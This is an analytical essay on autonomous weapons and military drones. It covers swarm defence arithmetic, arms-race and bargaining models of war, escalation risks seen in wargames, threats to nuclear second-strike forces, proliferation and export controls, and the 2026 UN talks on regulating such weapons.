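When both armies are small, the defender holds the front thinly and the attacker exploits the gaps. As both armies grow, the attacker runs out of room to concentrate its forces, while the defender fills the remaining gaps. The Ukrainian front looks much like the bottom of the table. Drones let a few soldiers watch and strike a wide area, so a large force has few thinly defended places to break through.

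Missile defence works differently. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a standard formula for the expected number of hits on a ship:

hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A).

If an interceptor has a 50% chance of destroying its target, and a missile that gets through has an 80% chance of hitting the ship, then 100 missiles against 100 interceptors produce 40 hits, and 1,000 against 1,000 produce 400. Growth on both sides therefore only helps the attacker. To change this, the defender would need a solid wall of interceptors, which would probably get in each other's way.

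Drone swarms could favour either the attacker or the defender. Defensive drones can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn, so they might be able to fill the air around whatever they are protecting, which missiles cannot do. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected growth in swarms to help the attacker at first, and considered it "plausible but far from certain" that it would eventually help the defender. Their analysis assumes that other drones are the main defence, so it applies less directly if defenders rely mostly on guns or microwave weapons.

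The outcome then depends heavily on how many places need protection. If an attacker spends $50 million on 1,000 drones, a defender can buy 10,000 interceptors for the same amount at the prices used above. A defender with one air base to protect can send ten interceptors at each drone, and the formula gives less than one hit. If he has to protect a city of 100 districts instead, and interceptors cannot move between districts in time, spreading them evenly puts 100 in each. When all the drones attack one district, the interceptors there stop about 50 of them, and the attack produces about 760 hits. Giving every district the same protection as the air base would take a million interceptors, at a cost of $5 billion.

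Real cities would do better than this, because interceptors have some range and radar gives some warning. Against drones from another country, a defender can also place much of its defence along their route, as Ukraine does, which protects many districts at once. This helps far less against drones launched from nearby, as the attacks on Russian air bases showed.

An army can also reduce the number of places it must cover by dispersing, digging in, putting nets over its main roads and abandoning a position when holding it would mean too many losses. A city's people cannot do most of these things for long, and an attacker who wants to kill civilians can do so in whichever district he reaches. Choussat adds that buildings block the defenders' view and that missed shots may hit residents. Defences could therefore keep pace with drones on the battlefield and around air bases while leaving most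 civilians exposed, which matters for the claim that swarms are weapons of mass destruction.

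## Whether autonomous weapons cause arms races and make war more likely

Drones can make war more likely even where defences stop most of them. A government may buy drones because a rival has them, or start a war because few of its own people would die. It could also end up in a war because machines on both sides reacted before anyone could intervene. Most of the evidence comes from remotely piloted drones, which share only some of the political effects of autonomous weapons.

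### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, so they arm too. Suppose a country buys 100,000 attack drones to stop an invasion. Its neighbour sees that the drones could also support an invasion, and buys its own. Both countries have then spent a lot of money without becoming safer.

Two governments can enter an arms race even if both would rather not arm. Suppose each rates the outcomes at 4 if neither buys drones, 3 if it alone buys them, 2 if both do, and 0 if only its rival does. A government that thinks its rival will buy with probability p expects 4 × (1 − p) from restraint and 3 × (1 − p) + 2p from buying. Buying is better once p is above one-third, so both will arm if each sees a more than one-in-three chance that the other is secretly arming.

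The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and states cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Autonomous weapons are especially hard to tell from remotely controlled ones because, as Altmann and Sauer (2017) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, autonomy is largely a matter of software. Satellite images can reveal how many missile silos a country has, but not whether its drones will wait for a pilot's permission to fire. A government that shows restraint would therefore struggle to prove it, and its rival would remain suspicious.

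Altmann and Sauer, who belong to a committee of academics that campaigns for limits on military robots, also expect a race for speed. A remotely piloted drone must wait for its pilot's signal, so it reacts more slowly than one that decides for itself. An army that expects to face autonomous weapons therefore has a reason to make its own drones autonomous. In March 2016 Bob Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, said that the United States would let machines make lethal decisions only where events moved faster than human reactions. But he added that it might have to reconsider if it faced a competitor more willing to delegate those decisions.

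Researchers disagree about whether arms races lead to war. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace reported that 23 of 28 serious disputes between countries in an arms race had ended in war, compared with 3 of 71 other disputes. Critics pointed out that he had counted each world war as many separate wars between pairs of countries, and later studies found a much weaker connection. Countries also arm because they expect a war, so some of the connection would exist even if arms races did not cause wars.

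### American, Chinese and Russian programmes

The United States made AI and robotics central to its "third offset" strategy of 2014, which aimed to counter rising powers. In 2023 it announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. The Pentagon's budget request for the 2026 financial year listed autonomous systems separately for the first time, at $13.4 billion.

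Ferguson (2026) writes in an opinion essay, *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, that the Pentagon published a plan in December 2025 to increase military drone production to 300,000 by 2027. Ferguson calculates that this is about a twentieth of what Ukraine makes. The US Navy's first carrier-based drones received approval for initial production only in May 2026.

In 2017 China announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and its armed forces aim to largely complete their modernisation by 2035, as the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, reported in 2020. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" has also drawn major universities into AI weapons programmes. Ferguson expects Chinese manufacturers to make 8 to 15 million drones in 2026. That total appears to include civilian drones, so it measures what Chinese factories could make in a war rather than the size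 of China's arsenal. He also cites Chinese displays of more than 30,000 coordinated drones, but drones in a light show usually follow planned routes and nobody shoots at them, so the displays are weak evidence of how a swarm would fight.

Russia mass-produces drones for its war in Ukraine, although Ferguson thinks it lags badly in chips, data centres and AI models. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) reports that China and Russia have both said large-scale automation of their forces should begin between 2028 and 2030. Neither country publishes figures that can be compared with the American budget.

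### Rivalry or imitation

The dates suggest that rivalry came before the war in Ukraine. The American strategy of 2014 and the Chinese plan of 2017 both predate Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and American officials presented Replicator as an answer to China's advantage in numbers.

The war seems to have changed what governments buy. Before it, the best-known American projects were large, stealthy aircraft such as the X-47B, which could land itself on an aircraft carrier. The plan for 300,000 drones looks much more like Ukraine's reliance on cheap, expendable weapons. Ukraine also created a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems in 2024, and Russia followed its example in 2025.

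The clearest case of two sides reacting to each other is the war between Russia and Ukraine. Russia turned to jet-powered drones within weeks of Ukraine's success with interceptors. Because the two countries were already at war, this shows how fast an arms race can move but doesn't show that one would start in peacetime.

The American response to China has been slow by comparison. Ferguson blames a rigid defence establishment that depends on expensive crewed ships and aircraft. If he is right, institutions can hold back an arms race for years, whatever the strategic incentives. His essay also shows how an arms race could speed up. He argues that the United States will need investment comparable to the nuclear programmes of the Cold War to remain a superpower, partly citing Chinese production figures that combine military and civilian drones. A Chinese writer could argue for similar investment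 by citing America's lead in AI.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear that countries could also compete for the resources needed to develop these weapons. Chips, data and AI experts have been concentrated in a few countries, and governments may try to protect their advantage by restricting exports and research. They compare this to the conflicts over oil that followed the mechanisation of armies. The comparison is still speculative, since no country has gone to war over chips.

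### Wars without the attacker's dead

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has argued that robots would make it easier for rich countries to invade poor ones, because fewer of their soldiers would die and voters would have less reason to turn against the war. Destroyed robots would still cost money.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues make the same argument. They expect a country with many autonomous weapons to face less opposition at home to a war of aggression against a weak opponent. Between equally matched countries, they expect more small clashes, any of which could escalate. They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons cause no more civilian deaths than soldiers do, so their argument does not depend on the weapons killing indiscriminately. Even if autonomous weapons halved the deaths in each war, total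 deaths would rise by half if wars became three times as frequent.

They also expect weaker countries that cannot kill an invader's soldiers to find other ways to hurt the attacker, which may include terrorism, assassination or attacks on civilians. That is a further harm, but it also limits Hinton's argument, because an attacker that expects bombs in its own cities cannot count on a war without casualties.

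### A bargaining model of war

If fighting takes fewer lives and less money, war does not necessarily become more likely, because threats to fight also become more credible and the other side may give way. War destroys lives and property, so both sides should prefer a settlement that gives each what it could expect from fighting, without the damage. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to find one.

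Suppose countries A and B dispute something worth 1, such as a province they could divide. A will win a war with probability 0.6 and knows it, but B believes A's chance is 0.45. If war would do each side damage worth 0.2, A expects 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 from fighting and will accept any share above that. B expects 0.55 − 0.2 = 0.35, so it will give A up to 0.65 to avoid a war. Both countries would therefore prefer any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.65 to a war.

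| Cost to A | Cost to B | Least A accepts | Most B offers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.65 | Peace |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.5 | War |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.65 | Peace, on worse terms for B |

In general, a settlement is possible only if

cost to A + cost to B ≥ A's estimate of its chance of winning − B's estimate of A's chance.

In the example, the two estimates differ by 0.15. If war would cause each side losses of 0.2, the combined losses of 0.4 are well above that difference, so some division satisfies both sides. If each side would lose only 0.05, the combined losses of 0.1 are below the difference, and no division satisfies both. Lower losses therefore make war more likely, because smaller disagreements are enough to prevent a settlement.

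The last row corresponds to Hinton's example of a rich country with robots and a poor one without them. Only A's cost has fallen, and a deal is still possible. But the smallest share that A will accept rises from 0.4 to 0.55, so B may lose much of the province without any fighting. Robots would then increase coercion rather than war, and counting wars would miss the harm.

A fall in one side's cost of war can still cause a war if the two sides disagree more about who would win. If B put A's chance of winning at only 0.3, it would offer at most 0.5. A would accept that if war cost it 0.2 but refuse if war cost it only 0.05. Hinton's fear is therefore most plausible when a poor country badly underestimates a robot army, which could easily happen if nobody has seen that army fight.

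Robots could narrow or widen the disagreement. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, cites a proposal that surveillance drones could prevent wars by revealing an enemy's preparations, which would bring the two estimates closer. But the quality of an autonomous weapon depends on its software, and a government cannot reveal that software without helping its enemy defeat the weapon.

Robots may also reduce an attacker's losses less than the example assumes. They spare its soldiers, but they do not protect its cities from missiles or its trade from blockades. Russia and Ukraine have both suffered heavy losses in their war despite using drones.

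Fearon identified another cause of war, which has little to do with the losses from fighting. A country may fight now because it expects to be weaker later and cannot trust its rival's promises. Suppose A could win everything in dispute with probability 0.6 today, but only 0.3 once B's new drone factories have run for a year. If fighting loses A the equivalent of 0.05 of what is in dispute, A can secure an average share of 0.55 by fighting now. If it waits, B will need to offer it only 0.25 after the first year. Even if B gave A everything for that first year, A's average over ten years would be 0.325. B could promise more, but would have no reason to keep its promise once it was stronger.

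This conflict would happen even if war caused heavy losses. With losses of 0.2, A would still get 0.4 from fighting and an average of only 0.19 from waiting. The danger comes from how fast the balance of power changes, so rapid growth in robot production could cause a war even if robots did not reduce the losses from fighting.

### Public support for drone strikes

Hinton's argument also assumes that voters and leaders care who is at risk. Lin-Greenberg reviews research finding that the American public is more willing to support using drones than crewed aircraft, and that presidents and national security officials share this preference. Some of these studies are survey experiments, which give people the same scenario but vary the weapon, so a difference in support must come from the weapon.

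Donald Trump gave a similar reason in June 2019, after Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million. He stressed that nobody had been on board and said it would have made a big difference if someone had. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead of bombing.

This supports part of Hinton's argument, but voters who approve of a drone strike may not approve of an invasion. Lin-Greenberg also cites studies suggesting that the public cares more about a war's aims and chances of success than about casualties. If so, robots would increase support for popular wars more than for unpopular ones. In dictatorships, where voters matter less, fear of casualties may already have been a weaker restraint on war.

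### Fighting at machine speed

The most distinctive danger of autonomous weapons is that they could start a war no government chose. Some ships and vehicles already carry defences that fire at incoming missiles without waiting for a person, because a person would react too slowly. Altmann and Sauer regard these as forerunners of autonomous weapons, which would operate for longer, in less predictable surroundings and against a wider range of targets. They fear such weapons would create crisis instability, meaning pressure to attack before there is time to check the facts.

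Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who coined "precise mass", examined this danger in *When Speed Kills* (2019), which he presented in a talk for the research organisation GovAI. He considered the consequences of autonomous weapons acting faster and of people having less control over what the weapons do in battle. In remarks summarised in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*, he saw a potentially large risk to crisis stability from ordinary military uses of autonomy. Fighting at machine speed can bring victory or defeat sooner, and the prospect of a quicker defeat adds to the pressure to strike first.

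Critics of autonomous weapons often compare this danger to the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes and mostly recovered within about half an hour. US regulators found that a fund manager's program had begun to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts at a rate based on the volume of trading, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This increased the volume of trading, so the first program sold even faster. The interaction between the programs caused the crash, even though each program did what its designers intended.

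Armed drones could get into a similar loop. Two navies might, for example, each program their patrol drones to move closer when the other side's drones do, and to fire if one of their own is destroyed. One collision could then start an exchange of fire before an officer on either side had noticed.

A neutral party stopped the crash. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused trading in the futures for five seconds, after which prices began to recover, and exchanges later cancelled many of the most extreme trades. Two hostile navies have no neutral party to pause the fighting, and deaths can't be reversed as trades can.

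In another respect the comparison exaggerates the danger. Price changes can spread around the world in a fraction of a second, but drones take minutes or hours to reach new targets and can run out of ammunition. Drones could start a skirmish by themselves, but somebody would normally have to send more forces to turn it into a war. Leaders would have time to stop, though they might not if they believed the enemy had attacked deliberately.

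Automated weapons have already killed people by mistake without causing a wider war. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British aircraft and an American one, killing three airmen. Because the victims were on the same side, the shootdowns led to an investigation. The same error against a rival's aircraft during a crisis might have escalated the conflict.

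People who supervise software can also trust its output too readily. A commander who approves every recommendation in two seconds adds little protection. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, warn about this tendency, known as automation bias, but they also expect some uses of autonomy to make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time to decide.

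### RAND's wargame

No two countries have yet faced each other in a crisis with large autonomous forces, so researchers use wargames, in which people play out an imagined conflict. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), a RAND report, describes a wargame set in a future East Asia. China dominates the region while the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance its power, and every side has autonomous weapons.

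The Sasakawa Peace Foundation gives an account of the moves:

- China announces that it will impose its will on the region. The United States responds with a cyberattack on a Chinese aircraft carrier, which has little effect.
- Japan and the United States hold a large exercise, with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy. China only watches.
- On the advice of its AI, China sends one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans cannot see the point of this, and the blockade fails.
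- China begins unrestricted submarine warfare and sinks an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
- Japan and the United States send aircraft to hunt the submarines, and China shoots down uncrewed ones. The allies then sink a crewed Chinese submarine, which causes the first deaths.
- China fires missiles at the allied fleets and causes casualties. The fleets withdraw and China declares victory, while the Americans consider an attack on its carriers.

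Yuna Wong, who led the study, had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anybody caring. In a 2020 RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming*, she said that the first human deaths "really raised the temperature" and made it a different game.

Wong and her colleagues found that the danger was lowest when people made the decisions and machines did the fighting, because people could stop to think and the loss of a machine gave little reason for revenge. It was highest when machines made the decisions and people were in the field. The allies were closer to the safer arrangement and China to the more dangerous one. But the safer arrangement also left the allies reacting to China, which chose when to escalate. A government that keeps people in control may therefore reduce the risk of war but put itself at a military disadvantage.

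RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game, but the sequence of moves gives that conclusion only limited support. The most important steps, such as sinking the crewed submarine, look like deliberate choices by people who had misread each other. The AI's strangest suggestion, the one-ship blockade, caused confusion rather than an immediate fight. There was also only one game, and no comparison game in which the same players had ordinary weapons, so nobody can tell how much of the escalation the machines caused.

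The players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had in order to signal resolve. A government that sets its missile defences to fire automatically is telling its enemy that it may not be able to stop what happens next. This could deter an attack, but only because the government really has given up some control.

### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, designed his wargames to make the comparison that RAND's game lacked. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, which acted as American planning staff. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read the same scenario, except that the aircraft had a crew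 of four, all of whom died. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

None of the four drone teams proposed military strikes. They chose protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts and shows of force. Their players made jokes, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." All three teams that lost a crew proposed strikes. An army colonel on one of them said, "The gloves are off." Two of the three also sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

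Seven teams are too few for most statistical tests, but all three teams that lost a crew proposed strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the chance that the three teams proposing strikes would be exactly the three that lost a crew is 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers with a similar scenario. They too preferred a milder response to the loss of a drone, even compared with cases in which the pilot survived, so deaths alone do not explain the difference.

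Real incidents fit the pattern of states responding less forcefully to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 people, the United States responded with a large mobilisation.

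However, drones are also tempting targets because shooting one down draws a mild response. In another wargame Lin-Greenberg reports, players were more prone to shoot down a rival's drones. In an earlier version of his paper, he argued that drones make states use force more often but help limit escalation. MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, an article about his later book, quotes him as saying that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". States can now do things more hostile than a protest but less serious than killing someone.

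Whether the extra incidents outweigh the milder responses depends on two numbers:

expected wars = number of incidents × chance that each leads to war.

Suppose crewed aircraft would cause 10 incidents in a decade, each with a 2 percent chance of leading to war, for 0.2 expected wars. If drones caused 50 incidents, each with a 0.2 percent chance, the expected number would fall to 0.1. If each of those 50 incidents had a 1 percent chance instead, it would rise to 0.5. Lin-Greenberg's evidence suggests the chance per incident falls, but nobody has measured by how much.

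The effects of repeated incidents may also accumulate. Lin-Greenberg's players responded to one loss, whereas RAND's players went through a series of them. In RAND's game, attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft seemed to carry little risk until they drew in a crewed submarine. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated attacks on drones could provoke a stronger response, especially from a country with few to spare.

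The drones he studied were remotely piloted, but states would probably show the same restraint after losing an autonomous drone, since neither kind has a crew. However, he tested only what happens when a state loses a drone. His results don't show whether a state would hold back after a drone killed its people by mistake, when it would have to guess whether anyone had ordered the attack.

### Nuclear forces that depend on hiding

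A nuclear power deters attack by keeping a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to retaliate. Many of these weapons are carried on submarines or mobile launchers, which are hard to find. If robots could find them all, a government might believe it could win a nuclear war by striking first, and its rival might fire early to avoid losing its weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* concludes that AI's effect on stability will fundamentally depend on second-strike capabilities.

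Some researchers fear that networks of underwater, surface and flying drones could make the ocean "transparent", as Kallenborn explains in *Swords and Shields*. To see roughly how large the search would be, suppose a submarine could be anywhere in an area of ten million square kilometres, about the size of Canada. An underwater drone that travels at 10 kilometres an hour and can detect a submarine within 2 kilometres on either side would search 960 square kilometres a day, so covering the area once a day would take more than 10,000 drones. The real number would be higher, because the submarine also moves and may be quiet enough to escape detection at 2 kilometres. Ten thousand would be a small number of aerial drones, but underwater drones are more expensive and communicate poorly because radio waves barely penetrate seawater.

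Finding most of the submarines would not be enough, because a single surviving one could destroy many cities. If a country has four at sea and its enemy has a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each, the chance of destroying all four is only about 66 percent. To be 99 percent sure of destroying all four, the enemy would need a 99.75 percent chance against each one. Kallenborn also doubts that anyone could easily manage such a huge network and strike every target it found.

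A disarming strike with robots therefore looks very unlikely to succeed against a large, varied arsenal. Smaller nuclear powers are more vulnerable. Under the same assumptions, a country that keeps only one submarine at sea would have a 90% chance of losing it, though any land-based missiles or aircraft it had might survive.

Geist and Lohn (2018), in RAND's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, argue that what rivals believe about a technology can matter as much as what it can do. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reported from RAND's discussions with experts that better sensors and faster analysis could convince countries that their nuclear forces are increasingly vulnerable. A country that believed this might build more warheads or prepare to launch as soon as its radar showed an attack. Horowitz expects leaders who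 doubt their second-strike capability to be more likely to automate parts of their nuclear forces. Automated early warning could detect an attack sooner, but it could also raise more false alarms.

So far, drones have damaged nuclear forces that were not hidden. The aircraft that Ukraine attacked in June 2025 included strategic bombers, which can carry nuclear weapons but had also launched conventional missiles at Ukraine. In *Multi-Domain Escalation Risk*, Wan (2026) argues that the raid could have led to much worse escalation if Russia had seen it as a deliberate Western attempt to weaken its nuclear forces. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, and its land-based missiles and submarines still gave it a second-strike capability. A country whose deterrent was mainly bombers parked in the open would have had far more reason to panic.

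## Who can obtain robotic weapons, and whether agreements can limit them

The dangers of robotic weapons grow with the number of governments and groups that own them. An attack with autonomous drones requires three things, which spread at different speeds:

- The airframe is the flying machine itself, with its motors, battery and camera. Factories made about 16 million drones in 2025, and ordinary shops sell them.
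- The targeting software recognises a target and steers towards it. Anyone who obtains a copy can pass it on at almost no cost.
- The organisation consists of the people who buy, arm, store, launch and replace the drones. A small attack takes a few people, but a large one takes workshops, supply lines and training.

Russell thinks nobody can stop the software from spreading, so he wants governments to control the machines. He would have drone makers check who their customers are, program civilian drones to stay out of certain areas and build in hardware kill switches. Intelligence services would watch for anyone buying components in bulk. He cites American limits on how much uranium one person may own.

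Customer checks could stop a bulk order but not a buyer who makes many small purchases over time. If a thousandth of the drones made in 2025 were diverted, that would be 16,000 machines. However, a group that collected 10,000 drones ten at a time would have to make 1,000 purchases, which takes money, false names and storage space. The checks would therefore require more organisation from armed groups, most of which lack it.

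Russell also expects special-purpose chips to make possible autonomous weapons only a few centimetres wide, and says a million would fit in a shipping container. A 40-foot container holds about 67 cubic metres, which is room for a million cubes about four centimetres wide. Controls on airframes would be much harder to enforce if anyone mass-produced weapons that small.

### The prediction that drones would spread slowly

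The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016) that people had greatly exaggerated how fast drones would spread. They studied reconnaissance drones, advanced combat drones and loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target and then crash into it. Building them took laboratories, test facilities and experience that firms could not borrow from other industries, and using them took trained people and supporting infrastructure. Even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to build or use them.

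The prediction has held up best for the most advanced machines, such as the American carrier drones that received approval for initial production only in 2026. It has held up worst for one-way attack drones, including loitering munitions, which only have to work once. Iran, Russia and Ukraine now build them in large numbers.

Governments can also buy robotic weapons that they cannot design themselves. Russia has one of the world's largest arms industries, yet in 2022 it bought Shahed drones from Iran and then set up a factory to make them. This supports the Gillis' claim that design is difficult, but it also shows how quickly a state with money and a willing supplier can overcome that difficulty.

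Buying drones does not give a military the organisation to use them well. In 2019 Jordan put its Chinese CH-4 armed drones up for sale only a few years after acquiring them. Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones to great effect against Armenia in 2020, but it had years of oil money, close Turkish support and an opponent with old air defences.

### Which governments bought armed drones

*Droning On* (2017), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Michael Horowitz, examined which countries acquired drones between 1994 and 2011. Countries that faced terrorism or territorial disputes were more likely to seek drones, and countries with advanced technology were more likely to get them. Democracies and dictatorships both showed more interest in drones than governments that mixed features of the two.

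With Joshua Schwartz, they studied the spread of armed drones from 2000 to 2019 in *Who's Prone to Drone?* (2022). A country's type of government made no clear difference in the first decade, but from 2011 onwards non-democracies were significantly more likely to pursue and obtain armed drones. The three researchers attribute much of this change to supply, because China began exporting armed drones in 2011 while the United States refused most buyers.

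American officials were following the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement that began in 1987. Its members agree to a strong presumption against exporting any missile or drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. China is not a member, so the regime had more effect on who sold armed drones to dictators than on whether dictators could get them.

Turkey has since become the largest seller of armed drones. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, attributed about 65 percent of sales since 2018 to Turkey, 26 percent to China and 8 percent to the United States. Turkey's best-known model, the Bayraktar TB2, carries about 150 kilograms, far below the regime's threshold. Its buyers include Poland, a democracy, and Ethiopia, whose government used armed drones in a civil war. Turkish sales have probably weakened the link between dictatorship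 and armed drones.

These studies mostly count large drones that carry missiles and return to base. They contain little about the small attack drones that cause most of the casualties in Ukraine. Almost any army can assemble these smaller drones from commercial parts.

### Armed groups and criminals

The Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, have done more with drones than almost any other armed group. In 2017 Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons in war zones, examined drones that the Houthis claimed to have designed and concluded that they were an Iranian model. In January 2022 the Houthis killed three people in Abu Dhabi with drones and missiles, and in July 2024 one of their drones killed a man in Tel Aviv, roughly 2,000 kilometres from Yemen.

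The Houthis are a poor guide to what a terrorist cell could do, because they govern millions of people, collect taxes and receive supplies from Iran. Russell notes that Iran's Quds Force has also reportedly trained militants to modify commercial drones for military use.

Criminals rely more on what they can buy. Mexico's defence ministry counted five attacks with explosive drones in 2020 and 260 between January and mid-August 2023. In August 2025, Colombian officials blamed a drone flown by a guerrilla faction for bringing down a police helicopter, and at least 12 officers died. That is a serious loss from one cheap drone, but far smaller than the mass attacks in *Slaughterbots*.

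People piloted nearly all these drones or programmed them to fly to fixed coordinates. The UN human rights office has warned that unless states ban autonomous weapons that target people, these weapons could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Autonomy would help such groups most where police jam radio signals or trace them to the pilot. Russell therefore expects assassination to become a bigger problem even if large swarms never appear.

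### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most cited case of an autonomous weapon in combat comes from Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that drones had hunted down Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops during the previous year's fighting with the government in Tripoli. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter with an explosive charge, among the weapons involved, and called it a lethal autonomous weapon with a "fire, forget and find" capability that needed no data link to an operator.

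The panel established that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, in breach of a UN arms embargo. It did not identify an attack in which the drone chose its own target, or anyone killed in one. It also did not explain how it knew which mode the operators had used. The manufacturer, STM, had advertised an autonomous mode, but that does not show that the operators used it.

STM's chief executive replied that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. This does not settle the matter either, because the drone is still an autonomous weapon if the operator presses the button only to start a search, rather than to choose a target he has seen.

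The case is evidence that an embargo can fail when a government decides to ignore it. Russell cites it as evidence that manufacturers supply such weapons to non-state groups. It is weaker evidence for that claim because the forces that received the drones, many of them militias, fought for Libya's internationally recognised government.

### Export controls and Chinese parts

Export controls work best on components that few companies make. In October 2020 Canada suspended exports of the cameras that the Bayraktar TB2 used to find targets, after reports that Azerbaijan was using the drones against Armenian forces. Within months, Turkey began fitting the drones with a Turkish-made camera. The suspension caused Turkey expense and a short delay, but it also gave Turkey a reason to stop depending on Canadian parts.

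Controls on ordinary electronics have achieved less. Ukrainian intelligence officers took apart a Shahed drone in 2022 and traced 40 of its 52 components to American companies, according to CNN. Most such parts are also used in civilian products, and distributors resell them many times. Governments can make sanctioned buyers pay more and wait longer, but can seldom stop them from getting a few thousand common chips.

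China has more influence over the supply of small drones than any treaty does. Its companies dominate the civilian market and make many of the motors, batteries, cameras and magnets in drones that other countries assemble. Russia and Ukraine both depend on these parts. In September 2024 China tightened its controls on drone components and banned the export of civilian drones for military use. The next month it sanctioned the American manufacturer Skydio, which then had to limit customers to one battery per drone.

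Both armies nevertheless kept building millions of drones. Intermediaries can relabel a shipment of motors as parts for model aircraft, and manufacturers elsewhere are learning to make the components. Chinese controls can hurt a particular firm or country, but there is little sign that they have reduced the total number of military drones. China also uses these controls to serve its own interests, so other governments have good reason to build supply chains that it cannot interrupt, which would give drone makers more places to buy parts.

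The United States has meanwhile loosened its export rules. In 2020 it stopped applying the missile regime's strictest limits to slower drones, and in 2025 it decided to treat large drones more like crewed aircraft. Officials argued that refusing sales had helped competitors without preventing anyone from getting drones. Turkish and Chinese sales figures support this argument, although every new supplier makes a future agreement harder to negotiate.

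### What the experts agreed in September 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm civilians indiscriminately. Its 128 parties make decisions by consensus.

A group of government experts spent three years drafting non-binding "elements of an instrument", which it adopted on 4 September 2026. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said in a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the elements describe what a lethal autonomous weapon is, confirm that the laws of war apply to it, and require human judgement and control. They also list measures to reduce risk and cover responsibility for violations.

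An earlier draft, the group's *Rolling text* (2025), described such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. On the last day, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the agreed wording depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its purpose or primary function. A drone that looks for any tank in an area counts, because the machine selects which tank to attack, but one that officers send against a particular formation they have identified does not. By this reading, a drone that can only follow a target its pilot has marked would probably not count either.

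Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes that weakened the text, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final version leaves out ethical considerations, the design and development of weapons, and any mention of predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The outlet RBC-Ukraine reported that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours on amendments and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike.

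The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had wanted stricter limits even before these cuts. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day and then returns to its normal route, where a weapon that still has the bus on its target list may kill the passengers.

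The elements also do little to control who obtains the weapons. Armenia regretted that the draft did not cover transfers or the risk of diversion, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session on 3 September. Austria regretted that the chair had removed a paragraph on manufacturing and other matters. The chair did so because some delegations thought the wording sounded like a treaty, and because softer wording might have weakened existing law.

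### The vote in New York and the conference in Geneva

In October 2026 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations. A News reported, citing the ICRC, that 163 states supported it. That was nearly the same number as in 2023, when 164 states voted for the committee's first resolution on the subject, five voted against and eight abstained (United Nations, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported 156 votes in favour in 2025.

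However, states voted for stronger resolutions each time. In 2023 they mainly asked the Secretary-General for a report. Russia voted against that resolution, but the United States did not. In 2025 the UN General Assembly called on the convention's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

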